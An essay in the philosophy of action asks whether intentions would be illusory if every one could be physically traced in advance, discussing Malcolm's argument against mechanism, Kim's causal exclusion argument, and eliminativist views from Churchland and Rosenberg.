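# Would intentions turn out to be an illusion if each one could be traced in physical matter beforehand?

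## What the question asks, and four things "illusion" could mean

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. It guides what a person does, and she can cite it as her reason. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether intentions would turn out to be an illusion if science could give a complete physical account of how each one arises. Some think they would, while others think the account would only show what intentions consist of. Neuroscientists who record brain activity before a movement have added data to the dispute. More recently, researchers who read the internal states of language models have too.

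Suppose a technician could scan every physical state in a woman's brain, her body and the room around her, and use the scan to predict correctly, every morning, what she will do and why. Nobody can make such a scan today. At 7:59 one morning, the technician completes a scan and prints a prediction that she will fill the kettle at 8:00 because she wants tea. The woman never sees the printout. At 8:00 she fills the kettle, and if someone asks her why, she says she wants tea. Did she intend to fill the kettle? If she did, did her intention play any part in her filling it?

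### Intention and its neighbours

The word "intention" covers three things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). At 7:50 the woman may already intend to make tea at eight, before she has done anything about it. At 8:00 she fills the kettle with the intention of making tea. She also fills it intentionally, which she would not be doing if she had knocked the tap with her elbow. Most philosophers of action now explain all three in terms of a mental state, and the definition above follows them. A minority, following Elizabeth Anscombe, disagree. On Michael Thompson's version of their view, to intend to make tea is to be already under way with making it, however little one has done so far. If Thompson is right, a scan of a single instant is poorly suited to finding an intention, because an action under way extends over time.

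An intention is also more than a strong desire. She may want a biscuit more than anything else in the kitchen and still not intend to eat one. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people use in further reasoning about what to do. Once she has settled on tea, she can stop weighing it against coffee, and she has to work out whether there is any milk.

Intentionality is different from intention, despite the similar name. It is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have it. Intentions have it too, but they also play a distinctive part in bringing about actions. Her belief that the kettle is empty is about the kettle, and so are the words on the technician's printout, but the printout doesn't intend to do anything. Finding a state about kettles in a brain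 or a computer is therefore not enough to show an intention to fill one.

Free will is also a separate issue from intention. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley held that the feeling of volition is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. He also held, as The Spectator reported in November 1874, that we are conscious automata with free will "in the only intelligible sense" of the term. Whether or not these two claims hold up together, they show that someone can deny that the feeling causes anything without denying free will.

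She can fill the kettle intentionally without consciously attending to it, for instance while her mind is on a phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) separates experiences with a felt quality, such as pains and tastes, from beliefs and desires, and warns that an argument about one kind may not apply to the other. The taste of the tea is a felt experience, while her intention to make it belongs with beliefs and desires.

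### What it takes to trace an intention

A physical trace is the chain of physical states that leads to an intention and the intended action. One can do at least five things with it (record, decode, predict, explain and control), and these are easy to confuse.

The technician could have a complete recording of the woman's brain, with the position of every ion stored on a disk, and still not know which part of it, if any, concerned tea. Decoding means picking out the part that goes with wanting tea and not coffee. A technician who can decode her intention may still fail to predict what she does, because the phone may ring at 7:59:30 and draw her out of the kitchen before she fills the kettle, even though she still intends to. Prediction doesn't require explanation. A neighbour who has watched her fill the kettle at eight on three hundred mornings can predict that she will do it the next morning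 without knowing why, and Greek astronomers predicted the motions of the planets fairly well without knowing what caused them. Someone who can explain an event state by state, such as an eclipse, may still have no means of changing it.

A theory of nerves and muscles might predict the first half of the printout, "her arm will move to the tap at 8:00", without using a word like "wants". Mechanism is the thesis that a complete theory of that sort would explain and predict every bodily movement. To add the second half, "because she wants tea", the technician also has to decode what she wants from her physical state.

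Much of the alarm about traced intentions is really about control. Malcolm (1968) argues in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* that a complete physical account leaves intentions nothing to do. He imagines a technician who can predict every movement of a boy running after a ball, then adds, as "what is worse", a technician who can produce those movements at will by altering the boy's nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* similarly compares an onlooker who could predict a whole life to someone watching a marionette that doesn't know about its strings. But nobody is controlling the woman in the kitchen, and she would still fill the kettle if the printout were torn up at 7:59.

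### Three meanings of "beforehand"

The technician's scan comes before the movement, but that alone should not trouble anyone. If intentions cause actions, we should expect something to happen in a person's head before her arm moves, and she may have decided to have tea ten minutes earlier.

A trace that comes before she is aware of deciding raises a harder problem. Suppose the technician could read "tea" from her brain at 7:59:50, but she would swear she made up her mind at 7:59:55. Benjamin Libet's experiments examined this kind of gap by comparing brain activity with the time at which people reported deciding. Such a gap casts doubt on when she says she decided, and perhaps on whether her conscious decision started anything.

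"Beforehand" can also mean before she was born. The usual illustration is the predictor that the French mathematician Laplace described in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). If an intelligence knew every force in nature and the situation of every thing at one instant, and could do the calculation, nothing would be uncertain to it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Just before this passage, Laplace applied the phrase "illusion of the mind" to the belief that the will can choose without any motive, but he still treated motives as causes of what people do.

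No such predictor could exist inside the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, mathematical work of the last two centuries has shown that an intelligence embedded in a world like ours could not have the computing power. Even the technician's more modest task would be hard, because physical influences can arrive at the speed of light. A scan that guaranteed the prediction about the kettle a full minute ahead would have to cover everything within about 18 million kilometres. The predictor illustrates determinism, the idea that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. Determinism could be true even if nobody could ever do the calculations.

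The same entry gives an example of how much the starting point matters. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. The causes close to the act (the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, he enjoyed earlier Saturdays) look like his reasons. If we cite the state of the world in 1900 instead, the cause seems to have nothing to do with him. Yet the world in 1900 leads to the beer only through the entire physical state of the world at the later time, which includes Ted. In the same way, a trace of the kettle that starts before the woman's birth is longer than the technician's, but it still has to run through her brain at 7:59. Its length bears on whether she is the ultimate source of what she does, which is a question about free will.

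### Four senses of "illusion"

Intentions might be absent. The woman fills the kettle, but nothing in her amounts to being settled on tea, and "because she wants tea" is as false an explanation of what she does as "because Zeus is angry" is of thunder. This would be true only if the complete physical account contained nothing that does what an intention does, or if the idea of an intention included something that no physical account could supply. Eliminativists, who expect a mature science to drop beliefs, desires and intentions, think that intentions are absent in this sense. The psychologist Stan Klein, in *Be Careful what you Wish for*, objects that an illusion is itself an event, and so as real as any other experience. That is true, but a real experience of intending doesn't show that there is an intention, just as a real experience of seeing a mirage doesn't show that there is water.

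Or intentions might be idle, meaning that they exist but have no effect. Huxley compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. For this to be true, her intention would have to be something over and above her brain state, and the brain state would have to cause both the intention and the movement, without the intention influencing the movement. Observation alone cannot rule this out. Even if she would never have filled the kettle without intending to, it doesn't follow that the intention caused her to fill it. Defenders of the idle view point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism that it may be equally true that a storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen, yet falling barometers do not cause storms.

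Klein thinks the idle view has an absurd consequence. At 7:50 the woman can tell anyone who asks that she will fill the kettle at eight. Klein argues that if her intention does nothing to bring that about, her knowledge of it must be precognition, since a physical state can carry information only about the moment at which it occurs. The barometer is a counterexample to this argument too. The needle's present position doesn't influence the weather, but it is still a decent guide to tomorrow's weather, because the falling pressure that moves the needle also leads to the storm. An idle intention could be a guide to her own movements for the same reason.

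Intentions might instead be misreported. The woman does have an intention, and it leads her to act, but she misreports when she formed it or why. Showing this requires evidence of the intention that does not depend on her word, such as a trace showing that she had already decided at 7:58, or that she wanted to escape a conversation in the next room when she says she wanted tea. Such evidence counts against the claim that intentions are absent, because she did make a decision even if she dated it wrongly.

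The psychologist Daniel Wegner's position shows how easily these senses can be confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports that Wegner, drawing on Libet, argued that conscious intending is a product of the nonconscious processes that actually cause action, and concluded that free will is "an illusion". On this view, the conscious episode doesn't cause the action. But the nonconscious processes may include an intention that the person became aware of late. If so, her intention was a cause all along, and she only misreported it.

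Finally, intentions might be observer-dependent, existing only for observers with our limits. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) takes up Robert Nozick's suggestion of Martians so clever that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict everything people do by calculating how particles will behave, and never need to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If having an intention were only a matter of how useful it is for others to treat one as having it, the woman would have an intention for her neighbours and none for the Martians, just as the shape of a constellation depends on where one stands. Dennett denies that intentions are like this, because the Martians would be missing a real pattern.

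### The argument for illusion

The case for saying that a complete trace would do away with intentions comes down to four premises.

1. Every intention has a complete physical trace.
2. The trace suffices for the behaviour.
3. What suffices for the behaviour leaves the intention no work to do.
4. An intention that does no work is not real.

Therefore there are no intentions.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that intentions are idle; concluding that they are absent requires premise 4. The argument does not need determinism. If physics turns out to involve chance, we can restate premise 2 as the claim that the physical states fix the probability that she fills the kettle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, this changes nothing of substance.

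Dualists who think an immaterial mind can form intentions with no physical history reject premise 1. Dualists like Descartes, who think the mind acts on the body, reject premise 2, because on their view the physical states alone would not have moved her arm. Reductionists reject premise 3 because they hold that the intention is itself physical. Compatibilists also reject it, because they hold that the intention is distinct from its physical basis and that both can cause the movement. Huxley and other epiphenomenalists accept the first three premises but reject premise 4, because they think an intention that causes nothing still exists.

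Premise 3 needs the most scrutiny. It is very plausible if her intention is separate from the physical states, because those states already sufficed to fill the kettle. But the complete scan does not show that her intention is separate. If it is some of the activity that the technician scanned at 7:59, then it was part of what sufficed.

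## The view that a complete physical account leaves intentions nothing to do

Norman Malcolm considers a man who climbs a ladder to get back a hat that has blown onto a roof. Malcolm argues that if physiologists could fully explain every movement the man makes on the ladder, then the man does not climb because he wants his hat. Malcolm concludes that such a man would have no wants or intentions at all. Much of the argument depends on what the words "want" and "intend" mean, which reflects the influence of G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, his contact with them was decisive for his development.

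### Two ways of explaining a climb

On Malcolm's account, a complete mechanistic theory would consist of laws stating that whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m. A physiologist who knew that the man had structure S and was in state q could deduce that his left foot would rise to the next rung. The laws would cover all his movements except those that an outside force produces, as when somebody lifts his arm for him.

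The everyday explanation starts from a different generalisation. A man who wants his hat back and thinks he needs a ladder to reach it will climb one unless something stops him. Many things could, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that somebody will take the ladder away while he is on the roof.

Suppose we rule out every obstacle of this kind and the man still stays on the ground. Malcolm concludes that he didn't really want his hat back, because someone who wants a thing, in the sense of aiming at it, goes after it when nothing prevents him. This generalisation is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it. Now suppose physiologists believe that state q raises a man's right hand. An experiment could refute their law, because no description of a neural state is connected in meaning with the movement of a hand. If they rule out broken arms and ropes and the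 hand still stays down, the law is false.

Malcolm admits that real cases can be unclear. For example, a youth says he wants to be a trapeze artist but keeps skipping his exercises. He may not have the goal, or he may have it but be lazy, and sometimes there may be no right answer.

Malcolm infers from this difference that neural laws could never be more basic than the everyday principle. He contrasts this with a case where one law is more basic than another. Suppose that people who go without food for a certain number of hours always become hungry. Scientists then find that fasting produces hunger only when the cells of the body are starved, and that starved cells produce hunger whether or not the person has fasted. The link between fasting and hunger depends on the link between starved cells and hunger, and would fail if someone fasted without their cells being starved. But a principle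 that is true by meaning cannot fail, so it cannot depend on neurons in this way. Even with a complete physiology, scientists could show at most that the principle applies to nobody, not that it is false.

This is right, but it doesn't show that the two explanations conflict. A sleeping pill by definition makes people sleepy unless something interferes, and no discovery in chemistry could overturn that. Chemists can still explain why a particular tablet makes people sleepy, and nobody concludes from their explanation that the tablet was not a sleeping pill. In the same way, facts about neurons might explain how this man comes to be in a state that makes him climb ladders to get hats.

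*Malcolm's Argument*, a step-by-step reconstruction from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, includes the premise that if neural laws cannot be more basic than purposive ones, the same behaviour cannot have both kinds of explanation. The sleeping pill case is a reason to doubt that premise. The reconstruction also concludes that no machine acts autonomously, because every machine's behaviour has something equivalent to a neural explanation. That conclusion depends on the same premise.

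### Would he have climbed anyway?

Some philosophers of the time thought the two explanations could never conflict. A. I. Melden, for instance, held that physiology explains movements, that reasons explain actions, and that neither has any bearing on the other. Malcolm disagrees, arguing that if the man's neural states sufficed for each movement, he would have gone up the ladder in exactly the same way without intending to get his hat or even to climb. Since a cause has to be something without which the effect would not have happened, he concludes that the intention would not have been a cause.

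Even if state q sufficed for the movement, what would have happened without the intention depends on whether the man would still have been in state q. If the wind had not blown his hat off, he would not have wanted to climb, but his brain would also have been in a different state, so he would have stayed on the ground. Malcolm needs a case in which the intention is missing but state q remains. The man would climb in that case, but whether it is possible depends on what an intention is, and physiology alone doesn't settle that. Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm almost immediately that the same action can have both a physiological explanation and one that cites the intention.

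Philosophers still disagree about which comparison shows whether an intention makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation describes Gus, who decides to turn on the light and flips a switch. If the event in his brain had kept all its physical properties but had not been a decision, he would apparently still have flipped the switch. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer reply that this test is too strict, because the physical properties fail it as well. If Gus had made the same decision through a slightly different brain state, he would still have flipped the switch, and nobody infers that his brain state was irrelevant. Louise Antony objects that the two cases are not parallel for philosophers who, like Donald Davidson, hold that no strict laws govern the mental. She argues that, on their view, we cannot say what the decision would have caused in a different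 physical form.

### Three ways out

Malcolm considers three ways in which a mechanist might deny that the man would have climbed anyway.

An identity theorist says that the man's intention is the neural state that moves him, so without the intention his movement would have had no cause. Malcolm answers that to check this we would have to find out whether the intention is located in the brain, which he thinks makes no sense. If we decided to assign it a location, we would be stipulating the identity rather than discovering it. This is a poor answer, because nobody had to find out where the temperature of a gas was before identifying it with the motion of the gas's molecules.

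Malcolm has a better objection to a second version of the theory, on which *having the intention* is the same property as *being in the neural state*. He asks how anyone could show that these are one property rather than two that always occur together. This is harder to show if different brains can carry the same intention in different ways. But *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, a reply to Malcolm, argues that a physicalist doesn't need the two properties to be identical. It is enough that on this occasion the man's wanting his hat corresponded to some complex arrangement in his body. Had he not wanted it, certain events in his nerves would not have happened, and his legs would not have moved as they did. That defeats the claim that he would have climbed anyway. It doesn't show that the wanting helped cause the climbing, since an epiphenomenalist could accept the same correspondence.

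The epiphenomenalist says that one neural state causes both the intention and the climb. If the intention had been missing, its cause would have been missing too, and so would the climb. Malcolm objects that if intention and behaviour are merely two effects of one cause, people might always have done the opposite of what they intended. He calls this objection decisive, and the result does sound absurd. But an epiphenomenalist can reply that we call a state an intention to climb only if climbing usually goes with it, so the people in Malcolm's imagined world would not have the intentions he gives them.

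According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson made a related point against philosophers who thought that reasons are too closely tied to actions by logic to cause them. He argued that logical ties hold between descriptions of events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but the fire still had a cause. Malcolm's objection therefore challenges epiphenomenalism but does not refute it. Escaping the objection this way would gain the mechanist little, because the intention would still do nothing.

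Malcolm's answer to the logical behaviourist is the strongest of the three. The behaviourist holds that intending to climb just is behaving in certain ways, such as talking of climbing, fetching the ladder and then climbing. If the climbing is part of the intention, the man could not have climbed without the intention only because the two cannot occur separately. Malcolm points out that people often intend to climb and don't. A man with one foot on the ladder may suddenly think how ridiculous he will look, and walk away. The behaviourist must then add "unless something interferes", and nobody can complete the list of things that might. Some of them, such as not wanting to look ridiculous, are desires and beliefs, which the behaviourist would also have to translate into descriptions of behaviour.

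So the identity theory, which would do a mechanist the most good, is the one that Malcolm answers least well.

### The door, the knob and the hand

Malcolm also uses a series of cases. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens. He then learns that an electric mechanism hidden in the door opened it at that moment, and that his turning the knob had no connection with it, so he did not open the door. He says that he at least turned the knob, until he learns that a second mechanism turned it independently of his hand. He then says that he at least moved his hand. A physiologist then gives a complete explanation of how his hand moved, which raises the question of whether he moved it.

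Malcolm thinks that if mechanism is true, it is wrong to say either "he moved his hand" or "he did not move his hand." Even "he moved it unintentionally" would be wrong, since that phrase applies only if people sometimes do things intentionally.

Malcolm notices that the last case differs from the others. A man normally opens a door by turning the knob, but he doesn't normally move his hand by doing something else. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the electric mechanism would have opened the door whether or not the man had touched the knob. A locksmith could also fully explain how an ordinary door opens by describing how the spindle turns and draws back the latch. That explanation needn't mention the man either, but it doesn't show that he failed to open the door, because the spindle is how turning a knob opens doors. To compare the man's nerves to the electric mechanism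 and not to the spindle, Malcolm has to assume that they would have moved his hand whatever he intended.

*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* makes a similar distinction, arguing that a sufficient cause rules out only those causes that could have produced the effect instead of it. If I say that something is making my eyelid twitch, I deny that I am winking, but a physiologist who finds the brain signals that close my eyelid when I wink hasn't shown that I did not wink. The paper also claims that an intention as such could not move a muscle, because a muscle cannot understand what the intention is about. On this view, intentions explain actions and nerves explain movements. The two explanations then no longer compete, but the view doesn't explain how wanting a hat gets a man's feet to move up a ladder.

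The case of the technician who first predicts and then controls a boy chasing a ball raises the same issue more alarmingly. Malcolm adds that we might be unable to tell by watching whether the boy was being controlled, and might later learn that the same inner processes had occurred in both cases. If this happened often enough, Malcolm thinks, we would stop regarding other people's behaviour as the product of their intentions.

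But the two cases differ if somebody kicks the ball to the left. When the technician merely predicts, the boy sees the ball change course, his neural states change with what he sees, and he turns left. The technician can predict this without looking at the ball, but only because the light from it has already affected the boy. When the technician is in control, the boy goes left only if the technician sends him there. Control of that kind is like the motor in the door, and prediction is not, because control would produce the movement regardless of what the boy was after. If the technician instead recreated every inner process of an ordinary chase, including whatever normally makes up wanting the ball, an identity theorist would say that he had given the boy an intention, and the complaint would be about where it came from.

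### From no effects to no intentions

Suppose that Malcolm is right so far and that intentions never affect how anyone moves. Huxley would have concluded that intentions exist but do nothing. Malcolm thinks this position is incoherent. If a man intends to do something and nothing stands in the way, he will do it, and his intention will help to explain why. Mechanism rules out that explanation, so either nobody has intentions or something always stands in their way. The second option is plainly false in the ordinary sense, since people who want to swim to the far bank of a river are not all afraid of drowning. If neural causation itself always stood in the way, people would have intentions that never had any effect, and Malcolm thinks that the concept of an intention rules this out. He concludes that a mechanist must say there are no intentions.

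This is a defence of the last premise in the argument for illusion, that an intention which has no effect is not real. But the meaning of "intend" does not fully support that premise. It implies that a man who intends to climb, and meets no obstacle, climbs. The mechanist agrees that he climbs, so mechanism threatens only the claim that he climbs *because* he intends to. Malcolm treats the "because" as part of the concept too, and he may be right, since it would be strange to be settled on doing something if that never affected what one did.

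The argument can just as well be reversed. The man on the ladder obviously intends to get his hat, so his intention has effects, and any true physiology must be compatible with its having them. Malcolm knew that some philosophers would take his result as a refutation of mechanism. He didn't want to seem dogmatic about what science could discover, and argued instead that nobody could consistently assert mechanism.

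The conclusion also doesn't immediately cover every intention. A driver who brakes suddenly may not have intended to beforehand. Malcolm holds that her intention makes the braking intentional without causing it, so a theory that denied intentions any causal role would not rule it out. To include such cases, he turns to activities such as painting a wall, in which a man dips his brush in order to paint. If nobody ever did one thing in order to do another, nobody could intentionally paint a wall. Malcolm finds it hard to believe that there could be intentional acts without intentional activities, though he says he cannot prove this for every case.

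In a postscript he admits that he is not entirely convinced by his own position, and does not believe he has proved that the same movements cannot have both a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one. He is drawn to the view partly because speech tends to seem like mere sound to him when he pictures neurons producing it, and he allows that a misleading analogy may be behind this impression. He hopes the paper will provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

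### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim returned to the man on the ladder in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), a paper first published in 1989. According to the abstract of its Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim accepted that a climb can have both a neural and a purposive explanation, but on this principle they cannot both be complete and independent of each other. The principle still allowed for an intention that depended on the neural cause. Moore (2016) notes in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* that Kim at first declined to exclude dependent mental causes but later excluded them.

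*Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (Kim, 2005) gives the later and stricter argument. It has three premises, applied here to the woman who fills her kettle at eight.

1. *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Her arm moves to the tap, so something physical sufficed to move it.
2. *No systematic overdetermination.* When an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except where two causes each suffice on their own, and ordinary movements are not like that.
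3. *Distinctness.* Her intention is distinct from every physical cause of the movement.

It follows that her intention did not move her arm.

Closure implies only that a physical cause is always present, which doesn't by itself exclude an immaterial one as well. A main reason to accept closure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that physicists have never needed a separate mental force to explain a physical event, and probably never will. Philosophers also appeal to the conservation of energy, but C. D. Broad suggested that a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without adding to it. Lynne Rudder Baker would give up closure before giving up everyday explanations that mention the mind, because she thinks we have better grounds for those explanations than for an abstract principle. Her point has some force if the two conflict, and whether they do depends on the other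 premises.

Overdetermination does happen. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lit match falls into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the house. Because the match and the lightning are independent, it would be a bizarre coincidence if two such causes coincided whenever anyone lifted an arm. No such coincidence is needed when the causes are related. When Gus treads on Lilian's toe, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Gus and his foot cause her discomfort, and nobody thinks that only one of them can be a cause. Philosophers who hold that an intention depends on a brain state without being identical to it can say that the two are related in some such way. They need to explain what the relation is, and they have offered several accounts.

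How much the second premise excludes also depends on what a cause is. Kim thinks of causing as producing or generating, and if one thing has already produced an effect, there seems to be nothing left for another to produce. But if a cause is only something the effect depends on, an effect can depend on both her intention and her neurons. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

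The usual reason for thinking that mental states are distinct from physical states is multiple realisability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish, although different neural activity underlies the hunger in each. If so, hunger can't be identical with the human kind of neural activity. An intention to make tea might likewise take different forms in different brains.

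Kim also argues that if intentions are distinct from brain states, they can't cause other mental states any more than they can move arms. Suppose the woman's intention to make tea, M, leads to her decision to look for milk, M\*. Physicalists agree that what happens in her mind depends wholly on what happens in her body. So M\* depends on some brain state, P\*, and M can cause M\* only by causing P\*. But M also depends on a brain state, P, which is already sufficient for P\*. If M and P are distinct, M contributes nothing. Kim compares the sequence of mental states to the successive shadows of a moving car, which follow one another regularly although no shadow causes the next.

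The argument depends on the intention and the brain state being two different things. If her intention is the brain state, there is only one cause, and the second premise excludes nothing. The argument therefore threatens dualists, and also physicalists who say that mental properties are not physical. It gives no reason to think that an intention would cause nothing if it were physical.

Kim thinks that a physicalist who wants intentions to have effects should give up the third premise, and he proposes doing so by reduction. First we define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Intending to make tea, for example, might be being in a state that arises from wanting tea and leads one to fill kettles and look for milk. Then we find the state that plays this role in the particular person. If it is a certain pattern of activity in the woman's brain, her intention on this occasion is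 that pattern and has all the pattern's effects. We would identify the active ingredient of a sleeping pill in the same way.

Kim thinks that reduction of this kind works for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, but not for the felt qualities of experience. A drawback is that if different states play the same role in different brains, "intending to make tea" will not name a single kind with a single set of causal powers, the way "copper" does. But each person's intention will still cause whatever her brain state causes.

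The same premises can be used to argue that intentions are physical. If her intention moved her arm, and the movement had a sufficient physical cause, and there were not two separate causes, then the intention was physical. Many philosophers consider this type of argument the best one for physicalism, and Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, defends it against the charge that it is circular. So someone who accepts closure and rejects overdetermination still has to decide whether it is more certain that intentions have effects or that they are not physical. The claim that they have effects is hard to give up because, as Kim points out, without mental causes we would lose knowledge as well as agency, since reasoning and memory both involve some mental states causing others.

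Klein's recent statement of the case for illusion doesn't address this choice. He writes that if Laplacean determinism is true, intentions are "tricks of the mind" that mislead us into thinking our wishes have any influence on a physical world. He accepts determinism only for the sake of his argument about precognition, and leans towards thinking that intentions have effects. His reason for the conditional claim is that, on the determinist's view, physical processes cause what a person does and mental states don't. This assumes that no mental state is a physical process. Yet in the abstract of a draft of the paper, he lists the identity theory alongside epiphenomenalism among the views that would make intentions tricks of the mind. But on the identity theory, the woman's intention does move her arm, and she is right to think so.

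## The view that there never were any intentions, and the charge that it refutes itself

Malcolm argued that a mechanist has to deny that anyone has intentions, and he thought the denial put the mechanist in an impossible position. Eliminativists make the same denial willingly. They expect people to stop believing in intentions, as they stopped believing in the demons once blamed for fits and outbursts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts demons with light. Physicists overturned much of what people had believed about light, but they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, and nobody concluded that light didn't exist. Modern accounts of Tourette's syndrome include nothing like a malevolent spirit, so we say there never were any demons.

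Predictability doesn't show whether intentions exist. Electromagnetic theory predicts very well what light will do, and light still exists. Even if the technician predicted, year after year, when the woman would fill her kettle, an identity theorist and an eliminativist would disagree about what was in the scan. The identity theorist expects it to contain a brain state that is recognisably an intention to make tea, while the eliminativist expects only states too unlike an intention to be called one.

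### A theory that has not improved since Sophocles

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives the best-known argument for expecting this. He starts by claiming that our everyday way of explaining people is a theory, which he calls folk psychology. Its laws are so familiar that we rarely state them. One is close to the principle Malcolm applied to the man on the ladder, that people do what they think will get them what they want unless something stops them. Churchland points out that such laws have the same form as laws in physics. Physicists use numbers to relate a body's mass to its acceleration, and we use propositions, such as *that there is tea in the pot*, to relate a person's desires to her actions.

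If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and looking inward can't rule that out. People once thought they could simply see the heavens turning around the earth. Churchland thinks we may be making the same kind of mistake when we seem to notice our own beliefs and desires.

Churchland denies Malcolm's claim that such a law is true by meaning, but this matters less because Malcolm allows that the law might apply to nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an eliminativist doesn't strictly need the claim about theories. It is enough that our concept of an intention attributes certain properties to intentions and that nothing has them.

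Churchland gives three reasons to think that folk psychology is false. First, it leaves a great deal unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, and how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning, which it treats as a matter of forming and storing beliefs, because infants have to learn how to do that too. Second, he thinks it has stagnated. Over the last two or three thousand years, people have stopped explaining the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Third, it is isolated. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of how human beings work, and beliefs and desires have no place in it. To Churchland, folk psychology looks much as alchemy must have looked while chemistry was taking shape.

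The first two complaints are weaker than the third. Nobody cites the woman's desire for tea to explain how she sleeps or how her hand finds the tap. Leaving these things unexplained doesn't make folk psychology false, just as a railway timetable isn't false because it doesn't explain how engines work. The second complaint is stagnation. Sophocles' audience understood that Oedipus left Corinth because he took Polybus for his father and didn't want to kill him. We still explain his departure that way, and it is odd to count this against the explanation. Churchland answers that only a perfect theory has no need to develop, and folk psychology is far from perfect. But its defenders can admit that it is crude and still think it correctly explains why Oedipus left.

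Isolation is more serious because it bears directly on what a complete trace would contain. But in 1981 Churchland was guessing how neuroscience would turn out. He allowed that scientists might yet reduce beliefs and desires to brain states, and concluded only that we should take elimination very seriously.

He also describes a possible successor, in which neuroscientists represent the state of a brain as a set of solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the shapes move and interact. Any sentence that a person would sincerely assent to would be a one-dimensional projection of one of these shapes, like a shadow. The technician would follow the shapes to predict that the woman will fill the kettle. Her statement "I'm going to make tea" would carry some information about the shapes but leave out most of what was happening in her brain.

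Churchland counts this as elimination, because folk psychology doesn't describe the kinds of states that obey the real laws. Someone else might say that the technician has found out what intentions are, and that they are more complicated than we thought. W. V. O. Quine doubted that there was a real difference between repudiating mental states and identifying them with bodily ones. There is a difference in clear cases like demons and light, but the shapes are not a clear case. Whether they are intentions depends on how much of what we believe about intentions must be true of something for it to count as one.

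A functionalist would say that an intention is whatever state does an intention's job, however strange its physical makeup. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have argued the same way. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, a stubborn alchemist could have said that to be "ensouled by mercury" is just to be in whatever state makes a substance shine and melt, and that chemistry had vindicated alchemy. Churchland is right that this would rescue almost any theory. To do better than the alchemist, the functionalist has to show that the job is real, so that by grouping brain states according to it we learn things we would otherwise miss.

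### Rosenberg on matter and aboutness

Alexander Rosenberg, a philosopher of science at Duke University, has an argument that doesn't depend on folk psychology's record. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he writes that the deepest illusion we get from introspection is that our brains contain thoughts about things. In a further piece for the Center (2009), he argues that if beliefs exist, they are brain states, and so arrangements of matter. But one arrangement of matter can't be about another just because of its structure, composition, location or cause. Since beliefs have to be about something, he concludes that there are no beliefs.

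The same reasoning applies to intentions, because an intention to fill the kettle has to be about the kettle. Rosenberg accepts this. In a passage quoted in Secular Frontier's *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg*, he concludes that "there are no plans", because a brain with no thoughts about things can't make plans or act on them.

The argument depends on the claim that no physical relation could amount to aboutness. Rosenberg supports this claim by appealing to what philosophers call referential opacity, which the story of Oedipus illustrates. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not intend to marry his mother. Physical relations don't seem to work like this. If light from Jocasta reached his eyes, then light from his mother did, whatever he knew about her.

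But the physical difference may be inside Oedipus. Suppose his brain keeps two separate records, one built up from meeting the queen of Thebes and one from what the oracle told him about his mother. The first leads him to propose, and the second leads him to keep away. Nothing connects them until he learns that the queen is his mother. This could all be purely physical, and it would explain why he acts on one description and not the other. It doesn't yet explain why either record is about Jocasta. Philosophers have tried to explain that by what causes such records and what purposes they serve, and Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, judges that they came close but failed. Even if he is right, these failures are weaker grounds for denying that there are intentions than a proof that matter can't be about anything would be.

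Rosenberg now rests more of his case on neuroscience. His main example is work on rats, for which John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014. Cells in and around a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the animal is, which way it is heading and how large its enclosure is. Neuroscientists can use which cells fire, in what order and how strongly, to tell where the rat is and predict which path it will choose. They don't need to know anything about its past or treat it as wanting anything. Rosenberg concludes that nothing in the rat's brain has aboutness, and that the same is true of human brains, since they are built from the same kinds of cells in a similar arrangement.

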